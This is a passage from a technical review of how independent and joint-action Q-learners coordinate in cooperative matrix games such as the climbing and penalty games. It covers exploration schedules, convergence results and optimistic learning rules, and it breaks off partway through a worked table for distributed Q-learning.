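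*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves part of this argument for Q-learners that remember a limited number of past rounds. In a strict equilibrium, any agent that deviates alone does worse. If the agents' Q-values start close enough to those of such an equilibrium and the learning steps are small enough, then with high probability the actions with the highest Q-values never change. This holds whether the equilibrium is good or bad, but it doesn't show that agents starting elsewhere will reach one.

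For agents without memory, the main result comes from Leslie and Collins (2005), in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*. Their agents use a rule close to Boltzmann exploration but keep the temperature fixed. They also divide the learning rate by the probability of the chosen action:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + (α/P(a))(r − Q(a)).

Leslie (2004) explains in *Reinforcement learning in games* that an agent seldom plays a low-probability action, so each observation of it needs to have a larger effect. Dividing each update by the action's probability makes the Q-values of all actions adjust at the same average speed. Ordinary Q-learning lacks this correction, and the theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

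Leslie and Collins prove that in shared-reward games (which they call partnership games), the strategies of two such agents converge with probability one to a Nash distribution. There, each agent's Q-values are correct for the other's behaviour, and its exploration rule turns those values into its action probabilities. A Nash distribution generally isn't an exact Nash equilibrium, because the agents never stop exploring. At a temperature of 1, the climbing game has a Nash distribution in which agent 1 plays b more than 99% of the time, while agent 2 plays b 73% of the time and c 27%. Their average reward is about 6.7.

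Lowering the temperature brings the limit closer to an equilibrium, but that equilibrium can still be a poor one. Leslie notes that at low enough temperatures there is a Nash distribution close to any of the game's Nash equilibria, which here include (b, b). The proof also has technical conditions. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) restates the result and requires the Q-values to remain bounded, and Leslie's version for partnership games assumes at most countably many Nash distributions.

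Convergence results for larger teams are more limited. In 2024, Donmez extended the two-player result to larger teams in games where each agent's payoff is a sum of payoffs from separate two-agent interactions. The extension doesn't cover rewards that depend on three or more agents together, such as a bonus the team receives only when all members choose the same action. Donmez also keeps the Q-values bounded by capping the adjusted learning rate at 1. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) overlooks this work when it states that no convergence results exist for fully independent Q-learning with more than two players.

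Other proofs require larger changes to the learning method. Melo and Lopes have each agent remember its last m rounds, draw a random sample of K of them, and choose the action with the highest average reward in that sample. Their Theorem 3.1 shows convergence to best responses in weakly acyclic games, where a best-reply path leads from every joint action to a strict equilibrium. The theorem requires K to be at most m/(L + 2), where L is the length of the shortest such path from the joint action farthest from a strict equilibrium. The climbing game has L = 2, so an agent that remembers 40 rounds may sample at most 10. The method treats an action missing from the sample as infinitely bad, so an agent that has long played only b can return to a only by exploring.

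Decentralized Q-learning, which Arslan and Yüksel introduced in 2017, deals with non-stationarity more directly by dividing play into long batches. Agents revise their policies only between batches, so during a batch each agent learns against partners whose policies don't change. Martucci and colleagues extend the method to agents that keep exploring at a fixed rate and revise their policies gradually. They prove that if the batches are long enough, the agents converge to an ε-greedy Nash equilibrium in weakly acyclic games, for any ε between 0 and 1. In the climbing game at ε = 0.1, that equilibrium could be either (a, a) or (b, c).

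Other studies describe how the agents' behaviour changes during learning. With Boltzmann exploration, action probabilities change smoothly as the Q-values change. In 2003, Tuyls and colleagues linked this process to the replicator equations of evolutionary biology, in which actions that do well become more common. With epsilon-greedy exploration, the probabilities change abruptly. At ε = 0.05, the probability that agent 2 plays b jumps from 1/60 to 58/60 as soon as its Q-value for b passes its Q-value for c. In *Dynamic Analysis of Multiagent Q-Learning with Ε-Greedy Exploration* (2009), Gomes and Kowalczyk modelled these jumps with difference equations and compared the predictions with experiments in standard games. In *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration* (2010), Wunder, Littman and Babes analysed an idealised version of epsilon-greedy Q-learning for two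 players with two actions each, so their analysis does not cover the three-action games studied here.

How quickly agents revise their policies can also affect which equilibrium they reach. Martucci and colleagues show this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting although both would do better by cooperating. Their agents remember the previous round, and both cooperation and defection can be equilibria. Slower revision changes how many starting points lead to each equilibrium, but not the equilibria themselves. It can make either cooperation or defection more likely, depending on the differences between the Q-values.

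## Does a larger penalty always make failure more likely?

A larger penalty doesn't always make failure more likely, because the outcome also depends on how fast exploration falls and on which actions lead to the penalty. In the penalty game, a larger penalty makes both optimal actions look worse while the agents play at random, which should make failure more likely. Claus and Boutilier reported that pattern in 1998. In 2012, however, Matignon and colleagues found that independent Q-learners reached an optimum in 97% of trials at k = -100 when exploration fell at the right speed. In the climbing game, where the penalty is only -30, independent Q-learners reached the optimum in 16% of trials.

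### How k changes the average rewards

Let p(a), p(b) and p(c) be the probabilities with which an agent's partner plays each action. In the penalty game, the agent's average rewards are then

- Q(a) = 10p(a) + k·p(c)
- Q(b) = 2p(b)
- Q(c) = k·p(a) + 10p(c)

Against a partner that chooses at random, a and c each average (10 + k)/3 and b averages 2/3, so a beats b only if k is above -8. At k = -10, a averages slightly less than b (0 versus 0.67), but at k = -100, a averages -30.

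Now suppose the partner plays a with probability p and splits the rest evenly between b and c. Then Q(a) = 10p + k(1 − p)/2 and Q(b) = 1 − p, so a is better when

p > (2 − k)/(22 − k).

The threshold rises from 0.09 at k = 0 to 0.375 at k = -10 and 0.84 at k = -100, and it approaches 1 as the penalty grows.

These thresholds rise because the partner is assumed to play c as often as b. An agent that plays a incurs the penalty only when its partner plays c. If the partner never plays c, a beats b when p exceeds 1/6, whatever the value of k. If the partner never plays b, the threshold is −k/(10 − k), or 91% at k = −100. A large penalty is therefore a serious obstacle only while the agents still play both a and c.

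### How much exploration an optimum can withstand

Suppose both agents have settled on (a, a) and explore with the epsilon-greedy rule. Each plays a with probability 1 − 2ε/3, and b and c with probability ε/3 each. Putting these values into the threshold above shows that a stops looking best when

ε > 30/(22 − k).

The limit on the exploration rate is about 0.25 at k = -100 and about 0.03 at k = -1000. At a typical exploration rate of 0.1, k would have to fall below -278 before a stopped having the highest average reward. For any k above -8, the limit is greater than 1, so no amount of exploration makes the agents unlearn the optimum.

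The result is reversed for the poor equilibrium (b, b). If k is above -8, b no longer has the highest average once ε exceeds 6/(14 + k), which is 43% at k = 0. If k is -8 or lower, b has the highest average at any exploration rate below 100%. Heavy exploration thus favours whichever action does best against a random partner, and with a mild penalty that action is an optimal one. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) proves more generally, for a smoothed version of Q-learning, that changing the exploration rate can determine which equilibrium the agents reach, and that this can help or harm them, with no upper limit on the harm.

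The limits on ε assume that Q-values stay close to the true averages, which requires a small learning rate. At k = -100 and ε = 0.1, the averages are 6.0 for a and 0.07 for b. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single penalty lowers Q(a) from 6.0 to -4.6, and the agent switches to b. The learning rate would have to be below about 0.056 for Q(a) to stay above Q(b) after one penalty. With a larger learning rate, agents can abandon an optimum even when ε is well below the limit.

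### The penalty sweep of 1998

Claus and Boutilier varied the penalty k from 0 to -100 and measured how often the agents converged to one of the two optimal equilibria. They ran 100 trials per setting and used Boltzmann exploration with two cooling rates, multiplying the temperature by 0.9 or by 0.99 each round. The agents reached an optimal equilibrium less often as the penalty grew.

The plotted results are for joint-action learners. According to a footnote, "the general pattern holds true" for independent learners, but the paper gives no figures for them. It also doesn't give the starting temperature or trial length for the sweep. With 100 trials, each plotted frequency has a standard error of up to five percentage points.

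Claus and Boutilier considered convergence to (b, b) virtually certain at k = -100, because early random play leads both agents to prefer b. With a smaller penalty, an agent is more likely to have a lucky run with a or c and keep playing it.

Sampling error helps explain why success need not drop suddenly at k = -8. After ten tries of a against a random partner, the standard error of the average is about 2.6 at k = -10, several times b's lead of 0.67, so chance can easily reverse the order. At k = -100, the standard error is about 16 and b's lead is about 31, so a reversal is much less likely.

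### What tuning the exploration schedule achieved

Kapetanakis and Kudenko wrote in 2002 that no existing method for independent learners guaranteed the optimum when miscoordination was costly. Ordinary Q-learning can lack that guarantee and still often reach the optimum.

*A study of FMQ heuristic in cooperative multi-agent games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2008) reported success rates of 64% in the penalty game at k = -100 and 12% in the climbing game. Each rate came from 500 trials of 5,000 rounds, with the best exploration schedule the researchers had found. Their 2012 survey, again with 500 trials per game, reported 97% and 16%. Better tuning had eliminated most failures in the penalty game but hardly changed the result in the climbing game.

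The comparison between the two games isn't exact, because Matignon and colleagues (2012) tuned each one separately, largely by intuition and trial and error. The penalty game ran for 3,000 rounds, with a temperature of 5,000 × 0.997ᵗ in round t. The climbing game ran for 1,000 rounds, with a temperature that fell from about 500 to about 2.

They also tested how sensitive the penalty-game result was to the temperature schedule. In each of 1,000 trials, two independent learners started at a temperature of 5,000 and played 3,000 rounds at k = -100. A trial counted as a success if the learners' actions with the highest final Q-values formed an optimal joint action.

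| Factor applied to the temperature each round | Temperature after 3,000 rounds | Trials that reached an optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | below 0.01 | 0% |
| 0.99 | below 0.01 | 61.7% |
| 0.995 | below 0.01 | 84% |
| 0.997 | 0.6 | 96.6% |
| 0.998 | 12 | 73.4% |

The penalty is the same in every row, yet the success rate ranges from 0% to 96.6%. The two fastest schedules use the same cooling factors as the 1998 sweep. Claus and Boutilier's prediction of near-certain failure at k = -100 therefore fits very fast cooling but not independent learners in general.

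These schedules are not strictly GLIE, although Matignon and colleagues call them that. When the temperature shrinks by a constant factor each round, exploration falls so quickly that an agent that clearly favours one action tries the others only finitely often. This makes little difference over 3,000 rounds, but it means the 1998 convergence theorem doesn't cover these schedules.

### How a penalty can help the agents choose between a and c

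Matignon and colleagues attribute failures under fast cooling to exploration falling before the agents have tried the important actions often enough. The calculation below is an approximation that does not come from their paper, and it suggests a more specific reason. The penalty lowers an agent's value estimates for a and c, but it also makes those estimates differ as soon as the partner plays one of the two actions more often than the other.

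Subtracting the two averages gives

Q(a) − Q(c) = (10 − k)[p(a) − p(c)].

At k = -100, the expected payoff of a exceeds that of c by 110[p(a) − p(c)]. If the partner's p(a) is one percentage point higher than its p(c), the difference is 1.1, compared with only 0.1 at k = 0. A larger penalty thus gives each agent a stronger reason to choose whichever of the two actions its partner plays more often.

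Whether such a preference grows can depend on the exploration temperature. Suppose both agents use Boltzmann exploration and behave alike, and each Q-value equals the true average payoff against the partner's current behaviour. If each agent plays a in 25% of rounds, b in 55% and c in 20%, the averages at k = -100 are -17.5 for a, 1.1 for b and -23 for c. At a temperature of 40, the agents then play a with probability 28.9% and c with probability 25.2%, so the gap between a and c shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3.7. At a temperature of 20, the probabilities are 23.3% and 17.7%, and the gap grows to 5.6 points. This wider gap increases the difference between the Q-values of a and c, which widens the gap again.

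More generally, each such step multiplies a small gap by (10 − k)s/(2T), where s is the probability that an agent plays either a or c. The gap grows when this factor is above 1. Since s also depends on the temperature T, s and T have to be solved for together. At k = −100, the gap starts to grow once T falls below about 25. A preference grows only if both agents share it. If agent 1 favours a while agent 2 favours c, each has a reason to move towards the other's choice, and the two preferences tend to cancel out.

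Without action b, s would be 1 and the critical temperature would be 55. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) derives such a critical exploration rate for two-action games with several equilibria. Learning has a single stable outcome above that rate and three rest points below it. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) extends the idea to games with many actions or players. With many players, the exploration rate that guarantees a single outcome is twice as high in shared-reward games as in zero-sum games. In simulations, the predicted rate tended to be somewhat too high.

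Once both agents favour a, they rarely play c, so they rarely incur the penalty. Action a then only has to beat b, which it does if the partner plays a in little more than one round in six. The agents can therefore reach (a, a) even though a looked far worse than b at the start. They can reach (c, c), which has the same payoff, in the same way.

### Why the speed of cooling matters

The approximation also has a lower limit on temperature. As the temperature falls, agents that have not yet settled on a or c play b more often. Below about 0.4, they play a and c so rarely that a small shared preference for one of them no longer grows, and play stays at (b, b).

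The agents therefore have to settle on a or c while the temperature is between about 25 and 0.4. This gives them about 40 rounds with a cooling factor of 0.9, 410 with 0.99, 830 with 0.995 and 1,240 with 0.997, and they succeed more often when they have more rounds. At 0.997, the trial ends just before the temperature reaches the lower limit.

At 0.998 the temperature doesn't fall below 25 until about round 2,650, and it is still about 12 when the trial ends. Even if the agents have settled on a by then, under the approximation each plays a only 60% of the time and b almost all of the rest. Matignon and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.9, so one round in which the partner plays b can lower Q(a) from 10 to 1. If b has recently earned 2, it then has the higher Q-value, and the trial counts as a failure if it stops there. Some of the trials that failed at 0.998 may therefore have succeeded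 with more time.

If only the time spent below a temperature of 25 matters, starting at 5,000, 500 or 100 should make little difference. Matignon and colleagues tested all three starting temperatures with a cooling factor of 0.995 and found success rates of 84%, 85.3% and 84.8%. These differences are within the sampling error for 1,000 trials.

The approximation can't predict the success rates. With a learning rate of 0.9, a Q-value stays close to the last reward rather than to the average. One penalty takes Q(a) from 10 to -89, and two matches in a row bring it back to 9. Whether a small preference survives therefore depends partly on the order of matches and penalties. The number of rounds is also a crude measure, because agents try a and c more often at a temperature of 20 than at a temperature of 1. This may be why 350 rounds below 25 gave a higher success rate at 0.998 than 410 rounds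 at 0.99.

The temperature at which a shared preference starts to grow rises with the penalty, from about 6 at k = -10 to 25 at k = -100 and 216 at k = -1000. The approximation therefore gives no reason to expect slow cooling to fail at some very large penalty. Neither Claus and Boutilier nor Matignon and colleagues tested penalties beyond -100, so this remains a prediction.

Slow cooling also worked in larger teams. Matignon and colleagues designed a game for two or more agents in which the team receives 10 if at least half play a and the rest play c, but -100 if fewer than half play a and the rest play c. It receives 2 if at least half play b and the rest play c, and 0 otherwise. With three agents, a averages -7.8, b 0.67 and c -32 when the others choose at random, so b looks best at first. Independent Q-learners with a learning rate of 0.1 still reached an optimum in all 500 trials with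 three, four and five agents. The trials were long, from 30,000 rounds for three agents to 80,000 for five.

The two-agent version of that game also gave 100%, but this result is weak evidence about the ordinary penalty game. Two agents earn 10 when one plays a and the other plays c, so action a averages 6.7 against a random partner and looks best from the start.

### Why slow cooling does not rescue the climbing game

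In the climbing game the agents also avoid two actions at first, a and b. As exploration falls, they again have to settle on one of the two, but here only a leads to the optimum. For agent 1, the difference between their averages is

Q(a) − Q(b) = 41p(a) − 37p(b) − 6p(c).

The last term has no counterpart in the penalty game, where an agent gets 0 for either a or c when its partner plays the safe action. In the climbing game, agent 1 gets 6 for playing b against the safe action c and 0 for playing a, so it favours b more as agent 2 plays c more often.

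Suppose agent 2 plays c in 80% of rounds and a and b in 10% each. Agent 1's average payoff for a is then 4.4 lower than its average payoff for b. If agent 2 keeps playing c in 80% of rounds, a small chance preference for a over b is not enough to make a look better to agent 1, because agent 2 would have to play a in at least 15.7% of rounds and b in no more than 4.3%.

For agent 2 the difference is 41p(a) − 37p(b), where p(a) and p(b) are now the probabilities that agent 1 plays a and b. Agent 2 has no built-in preference for b, but it comes to prefer b to a once agent 1, following its own preference for b, plays b more than about 1.1 times as often as a.

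The same approximation shows the effect during cooling. If the agents start from random play and the temperature stays at 10, agent 1 ends up playing a, b and c 16%, 39% and 45% of the time, and agent 2 plays them 14%, 29% and 57% of the time. While still exploring heavily, both agents already favour b over a. Slower cooling gives this preference more time to grow, and the preference leads the agents to (b, b), where they stay. This would explain why tuning raised the success rate only from 12% to 16%.

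A milder penalty wouldn't remove agent 1's initial preference for b. If k replaces -30 in both cells of the climbing game, agent 1's average payoffs against a random partner are (11 + k)/3 for a and (13 + k)/3 for b, so b leads by 2/3 whatever the value of k.

### A later sweep with neural networks

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) repeated the penalty sweep with nine algorithms, including independent Q-learners that estimate Q-values with a neural network. Each episode had 25 rounds, and each setting had five training runs. Independent Q-learning's average return at the best evaluation point was 250 at k = 0, or 10 per round. At k = -25, -50, -75 and -100, it was 50, or 2 per round, so the agents had settled on (b, b) every time. The other eight algorithms gave practically the same results.

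The benchmark states that difficulty "strongly correlates with k", but its results show a single drop somewhere between 0 and -25 and no change after that. This fits the threshold of -8 better than a steady increase in difficulty. Every run already failed at -25, so the sweep can't show whether -100 is any harder.

These results look far worse than the 97% that Matignon and colleagues reached at k = -100, but the two studies tuned their learners differently. The benchmark chose its settings on tasks from four environments other than the matrix games, while Matignon and colleagues searched for a schedule that suited the penalty game.

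In the climbing game, the benchmark's independent Q-learners did better than in the penalty game with k = -25 or below. Their average return was 195, or 7.8 per round, with a reported spread of 67.82. The paper calls the spread a 95% confidence interval, but it matches the standard deviation of two runs at 11 per round, one at 7 and two at 5. On that reading, two of the five runs found the optimum, while none did in the penalty game at k = -25. Five runs are too few for a reliable success rate, but the order of difficulty is the reverse of what Matignon and colleagues found, even though the climbing game's penalty of -30 is slightly larger than -25. In 2026, *QSIM* still describes the climbing game as one in which many algorithms fail to settle on the optimum.

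## Would it help if the agents could see each other's actions?

Seeing each other's actions helps only a little if the agents still rank their own actions by average reward. It lets them separate the rewards of different joint actions, which an independent learner mixes up. But the joint-action learners in the 1998 penalty sweep had this information, and they too reached an optimum less often as the penalty grew.

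### How a joint-action learner chooses

A joint-action learner weights its joint Q-values by its partner's past behaviour, which gives each of its own actions x an expected value:

EV(x) = Σ B(y) Q(x, y).

The sum runs over the partner's actions y, and B(y) is the share of past rounds in which the partner played y. The agent uses these expected values in its exploration rule, where an independent learner would use its Q-values. In game theory, predicting a partner's actions from their past frequencies is called fictitious play. With several partners, the agent multiplies their shares, which treats their choices as independent. Claus and Boutilier accept this assumption but warn that the choices of agents that learn together can become correlated.

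Claus and Boutilier compared the two types of learner on a game with two actions per agent, in which the agents receive 10 if they match and 0 if they don't. The game has no penalty and no safe action, so the agents only have to settle on one of the two optimal matches. Agents that explored at random forever would not do this, because each action would match half the time and both Q-values would approach 5. Claus and Boutilier therefore used Boltzmann exploration with a falling temperature, which lets a small preference that arises by chance grow.

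In results averaged over 100 trials, both independent learners and joint-action learners learned to match within the 50 rounds plotted. The independent learners reached each of the two optima in about half of the trials. Joint-action learners were only somewhat more likely to match after a given number of rounds.

### Why the extra information changes so little

An independent learner that uses plain averages estimates the value of action x as its mean reward over the rounds in which it played x. A joint-action learner averages the payoffs in the row for x of the payoff table, weighting each by how often the partner chose the corresponding action across all rounds. Neither agent sees the other's choice before making its own, so as long as their behaviour is steady, the partner's action frequencies are about the same in the rounds where the agent played x as in all rounds. The two estimates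 are therefore nearly equal.

Suppose agent 1 is a joint-action learner in the climbing game that has learned all nine rewards correctly, and its partner acts at random. Its expected values equal the averages that an independent learner approaches, so it prefers c even though its learned reward for (a, a) is 11.

Joint-action learners have a small advantage because they learn more from each round. If agent 1 plays b in the matching game and its partner plays a, an independent learner lowers its value for b and learns nothing about a. A joint-action learner that knows the rewards lowers its value for b and also raises its value for a. Claus and Boutilier observed that joint-action learners' values were further apart, so Boltzmann exploration favoured the action with the highest value slightly more.

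More precise estimates don't help when the average reward is higher for the wrong action. In the penalty game with k = -10, an independent learner will have tried action a about ten times after 30 rounds of random play, so its estimate of a's average reward has a standard error of about 2.6. A joint-action learner that knows the rewards can use all 30 of its partner's actions, which cuts the standard error to about 1.5. But the average both are estimating is still lower than b's.

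Seeing each other's actions can even lead the agents to a poor equilibrium sooner. In the climbing game, an independent learner that had tried each action 100 times against a random partner needed about 32,000 rounds to switch from c to b once the partner settled on c. A joint-action learner with the same history only has to watch its partner, so it would switch after about 2,200 rounds and then move toward (b, b) rather than (a, a).

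Agent 2 would be slow to follow, because after watching agent 1 play c for so long, it would have to see about 14,400 more rounds of b before it expected more from b than from c. Beliefs built on long experience take a lot of contrary experience to overturn, and Claus and Boutilier call this inertia the key drawback of joint-action learners. They mention, without giving results, that basing beliefs only on recent rounds was of considerable practical value in early experiments.

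### Acting on the knowledge that a better joint action exists

An independent learner at (b, b) in the penalty game has no record that a particular joint action yields 10. A joint-action learner has this record, and Claus and Boutilier suggest it could deliberately play action a for a while to draw its partner away from b.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the game. Suppose both agents have played b for 100 rounds, and agent 2 always picks the action with the highest expected value. If agent 1 now plays only a, agent 2 will follow after 21 rounds. Each of those rounds yields 0 instead of 2, a total loss of 42, which the agents recover within six rounds of playing (a, a). The size of k doesn't matter, because agent 2 never plays c.

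In the climbing game, the team loses far more reward from the same attempt. After four rounds at -30, agent 2 switches to c, where the reward is 0, and it doesn't switch to a until agent 1 has played a for 328 rounds. The team earns 2,416 less than it would have by staying at (b, b), and it then needs 604 rounds at (a, a) to make up the difference.

Working out when to make such an attempt is a planning problem that quickly becomes intractable. Claus and Boutilier instead tried three simple rules, each of which replaces EV(x) in the Boltzmann formula with a different number. MaxQ(x) is the highest Q-value among the joint actions that include x, and y\* is the partner's action that produces it.

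- Optimistic Boltzmann uses MaxQ(x).
- Weighted Optimistic Boltzmann uses MaxQ(x) × B(y\*), so it discounts the best case by how often the partner has played the matching action.
- Combined uses ρ MaxQ(x) + (1 − ρ) EV(x), where ρ is between 0 and 1. Claus and Boutilier set it to 0.5.

With the true rewards of the penalty game at k = -10, the rules give these values:

| Rule | a or c, random partner | b, random partner | a or c, partner always plays b | b, partner always plays b |
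|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected value | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 2 |
| Optimistic Boltzmann | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Weighted Optimistic Boltzmann | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 2 |
| Combined | 5 | 1.33 | 5 | 2 |

In the 1998 experiment at k = -10, ordinary Boltzmann exploration sometimes led to an optimum and sometimes to (b, b). Optimistic Boltzmann did poorly. The other two rules reached an optimum every time, and Combined collected more reward while learning. Claus and Boutilier describe the experiment as preliminary and don't give the number of runs.

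Optimistic Boltzmann fails here because it gives a and c the same value of 10 whatever the partner does. Even if agent 2 has played only c, agent 1 has no reason to prefer c to a. Once exploration has faded, each agent effectively chooses a or c at random with equal probability. At k = -10, their average reward is then 0, less than the 2 they would get at (b, b).

The weighted rule breaks the tie by favouring whichever of a and c the partner has played more. The penalty does not affect its values for the three actions, which are 10B(a), 2B(b) and 10B(c). These are the same as the ordinary expected values in a penalty game with k = 0. Like the ordinary rule in that game, the weighted rule favours a and c early on but would stay at (b, b) if the agents ever settled there.

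Combined does account for the penalty, and against a random partner it ranks b first once k falls below -32. But it still keeps the agents from settling at (b, b). If the partner always plays b, Combined values a at 5 and b at 2 for any k, because the penalty applies only when the partner plays c. Combined loses this advantage in the climbing game, for which Claus and Boutilier report no test of the rules. At (b, b) in that game, Combined with ρ = 0.5 values a at -9.5 and b at 7, and ρ would have to exceed 0.9 for the agent to prefer a.

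Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, retested two of the rules, Optimistic Boltzmann and Combined, on a penalty game with noisy rewards, using 30 runs of 500 rounds. At a mean penalty of -20, both reached an optimum in nearly every run but incurred heavy losses on the way. At a mean penalty of -100 with noisier rewards, Combined still succeeded every time and Optimistic Boltzmann never converged. Optimistic Boltzmann's success at -20 is surprising because it had failed at -10 in 1998. One possible reason is that noise made the estimates for (a, a) and (c, c) differ, which would break the tie the same way for two agents that saw the same rewards.

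The 2003 tests also count against the idea that hidden actions cause the failure. WoLF-PHC, which doesn't observe the partner's actions and has no special device for choosing among equilibria, reached an optimum in all 30 runs at both penalties. The learners that Chalkiadakis and Boutilier designed to weigh the downside of exploring could see every action. Yet at a penalty of -100, the two versions with prior information about the rewards ended at the safe equilibrium in 22 and 23 of 30 runs.

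*Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* gives formal guarantees that independent learners can converge to the team optimum without seeing the other agents' actions. These learners need a different learning procedure from ordinary Q-learning, but no more information about their partners' actions.

### What would guarantee the optimum

Fulda and Ventura's theorem helps distinguish the coordination problems that observing other agents' actions can fix from those it can't. It assumes that every agent has learned a best reply, that no agent's preferred action rules out the highest reward (a problem called maximal shadowing), and that only one joint action yields that reward.

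In the proof, each agent has learned its best reply, so it plays its preferred action. Without maximal shadowing, that action is part of some best joint action. In a cooperative game, a joint action that is best for one agent is best for all, so if there is only one such joint action, every agent must be playing its part of it.

Only the shadowing premise fails at (b, b) in the climbing game. At (b, b) in the penalty game, the uniqueness premise also fails because there are two optima. The premises are sufficient but not necessary, so agents can still succeed when one of them fails. For example, both types of learner coordinated on one of the matching game's two optima.

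Fulda and Ventura list joint-action learning as a way to prevent shadowing, because an agent that sees its partner's actions can separate the high payoffs from the low ones. However, the agent also has to use that knowledge when it chooses. In the climbing game, a joint-action learner that knows all the rewards can still prefer c, which rules out the payoff of 11, because it values each of its own actions by averaging over its partner's behaviour.

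Seeing each other's actions also doesn't make an optimum unique, since the rewards determine whether there is more than one. It doesn't guarantee best replies either, because the agents still have to learn them while their partners' behavior is changing.

In Fulda and Ventura's own method, Incremental Policy Learning, each agent uses joint Q-values to identify the highest reward. It changes its action probabilities only when a round brings at least that reward, and then it shifts probability towards the action it has just played. In the penalty game with equal starting probabilities and a step size of 0.1, one round at (a, a) would raise each agent's probability of playing a from 33% to 40% and lower b and c to 30%, while a round that brought the penalty k would leave all three unchanged.

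A 2007 experiment tested this on games with five actions per agent, where five joint actions gave both agents a reward of 25 and the other rewards were random numbers up to 24. Agents that learned the joint values through random play before adjusting their probabilities consistently coordinated on a reward of 25. Agents that did both at once sometimes settled too early, before their estimates for the best joint actions had risen above those for worse ones. Smaller steps made this less common.

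### One controller or two agents

A 2026 example from Garrido-Merchán compares separate learners with a central controller that chooses both actions. With the actions renamed to match the other games, the shared rewards are:

| Agent 1 \ Agent 2 | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | -20 | 0 |
| b | -20 | 6 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The game has three equilibria, with rewards of 10, 6 and 4. A controller that knows the reward table chooses (a, a) for the agents and gets 10 immediately. If it had to learn the rewards, it would face an ordinary single-agent problem with nine joint actions to choose from, and a partner's behaviour would not affect the rewards it observed for each one.

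Independent learners that start with each action's average payoff against a random partner value a at -3.33, b at -4.67 and c at 1.33. Both therefore choose c and receive 4. Unlike (c, c) in the climbing game, this outcome is an equilibrium, so neither agent can gain by switching alone, and the team receives 6 less than the controller. Garrido-Merchán derives this from the averages without running an experiment. Early averages don't always determine where learners end up, as the slow cooling schedules in the penalty game showed.

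Agents that could see each other's actions could learn to coordinate in this game. Once both knew the payoff table, each could pick the action with the highest possible payoff, as Optimistic Boltzmann does. The highest payoffs for a, b and c are 10, 6 and 4, so both would choose a.

If the 6 is changed to a 10, the controller's problem is no harder, since it can order either (a, a) or (b, b), or toss a coin between them, and get 10 every time. Two agents that each toss their own coin between a and b match only half the time and average -5, which is worse than the 4 they would get from c. Both know the table perfectly, but neither can tell from it which optimum the other will aim for. As Garrido-Merchán puts it, treating the team as a single decision-maker preserves the optimal value but doesn't give separate agents a rule for choosing their parts. They also need a shared tie-breaking convention,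 a common random signal, or a history of play that favours one of the optima.

Wang and Sandholm's *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games* (2002) notes that a convention for breaking ties can fail when each agent receives its own noisy version of the reward. If one agent estimates the two optima at 10.1 and 9.9 and the other estimates them at 9.9 and 10.1, neither applies the convention, and the two agents pick different optima.

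Their method, optimal adaptive learning, relies on the history of play instead. Each agent replaces its learned payoffs with a table that gives 1 to every joint action it currently judges close enough to optimal and 0 to all others. This removes the penalties and the poor equilibria that have higher payoffs than neighbouring joint actions. The agent then chooses a best reply to a random sample of recent rounds. If the sample contains an optimal joint action and the other agents' choices in it all fit a single optimal joint action, the agent repeats its own part of the most recent optimal one. Wang and Sandholm prove that the agents reach an optimal equilibrium with probability 1, provided that they remember enough rounds and slowly tighten their standard for "close enough". For two agents, the memory must be at least four times as long as the sample.

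Such a guarantee says nothing about how long learning takes. Bab and Brafman (2008), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games*, tested several methods on a grid game in which two agents had to reach their goals together and could see everything each other did. The quickest route took four steps, and there were 11 optimal equilibria. After ten million rounds, these were the numbers of trials, out of 100, in which the agents had learned a four-step route:

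| Method | Optimal trials out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Joint Q-values, no coordination | 62 |
| Joint Q-values, shared order for breaking ties | 49 |
| Joint Q-values, shared order and exploration in unison | 100 |
| Optimal adaptive learning, epsilon-greedy exploration | 26 |
| Optimal adaptive learning, Boltzmann exploration | 49 |

The tie-breaking convention didn't help because, according to Bab and Brafman, the learned values of the optimal actions were rarely equal. They say the agents did better without it because early disagreements led the agents to try more joint actions. The game had no large penalty for a mismatch, so these failures came mainly from poor exploration.

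Agents that explored in unison alternated between exploiting and exploring on a fixed schedule, and always explored the joint action they had tried least. Since both had seen the same actions and rewards, each could work out the next joint action for itself and play its part. Observation let the two agents behave as if a central controller were directing them, but only because they shared a procedure set beforehand.

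## Can agents find the optimum by discounting bad outcomes?

Agents can find the optimum by discounting bad outcomes, even without seeing each other's actions, if each joint action always brings the same reward. Each agent remembers the highest reward that each of its actions has ever brought. Once its partner has happened to play the matching action, that number equals MaxQ(x), the action's best case. Claus and Boutilier designed their optimistic rules for joint-action learners and saw little that could be done for independent learners, which have no joint Q-values.

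Several later algorithms use this idea. They differ in how much weight they still give to low rewards.

### Remembering only the highest reward

Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced distributed Q-learning, in which a value can rise but never fall. In a repeated game, the update after playing action a and receiving r is

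Qmax(a) ← max(Qmax(a), r).

This version has no learning rate. A reward higher than the old value replaces it immediately, and a lower one has no effect. In games with several states, r becomes the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

Under a second rule, each agent plays its current action except when it explores, and it changes that action only when another has a strictly higher value.

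In one possible run of the climbing game, all values start at -30, the lowest reward, and both agents start with c as their current action.

| Joint action played | Reward | Agent 1's values for a, b, c | Agent 2's values for a, b, c | Current actions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (c, c) | 5 | -30, -30, 5 | -30, -30, 5 | c and c |
| (b, c) | 6 | -30, 6, 5 | -30, -30, 6 | b and c |
| (b, b) | 7 | -30, 7, 5 | -30, 7, 6 | b and b |
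| (a, b) | -30 | -30, 7, 5 | -30, 7, 6 | b and b |
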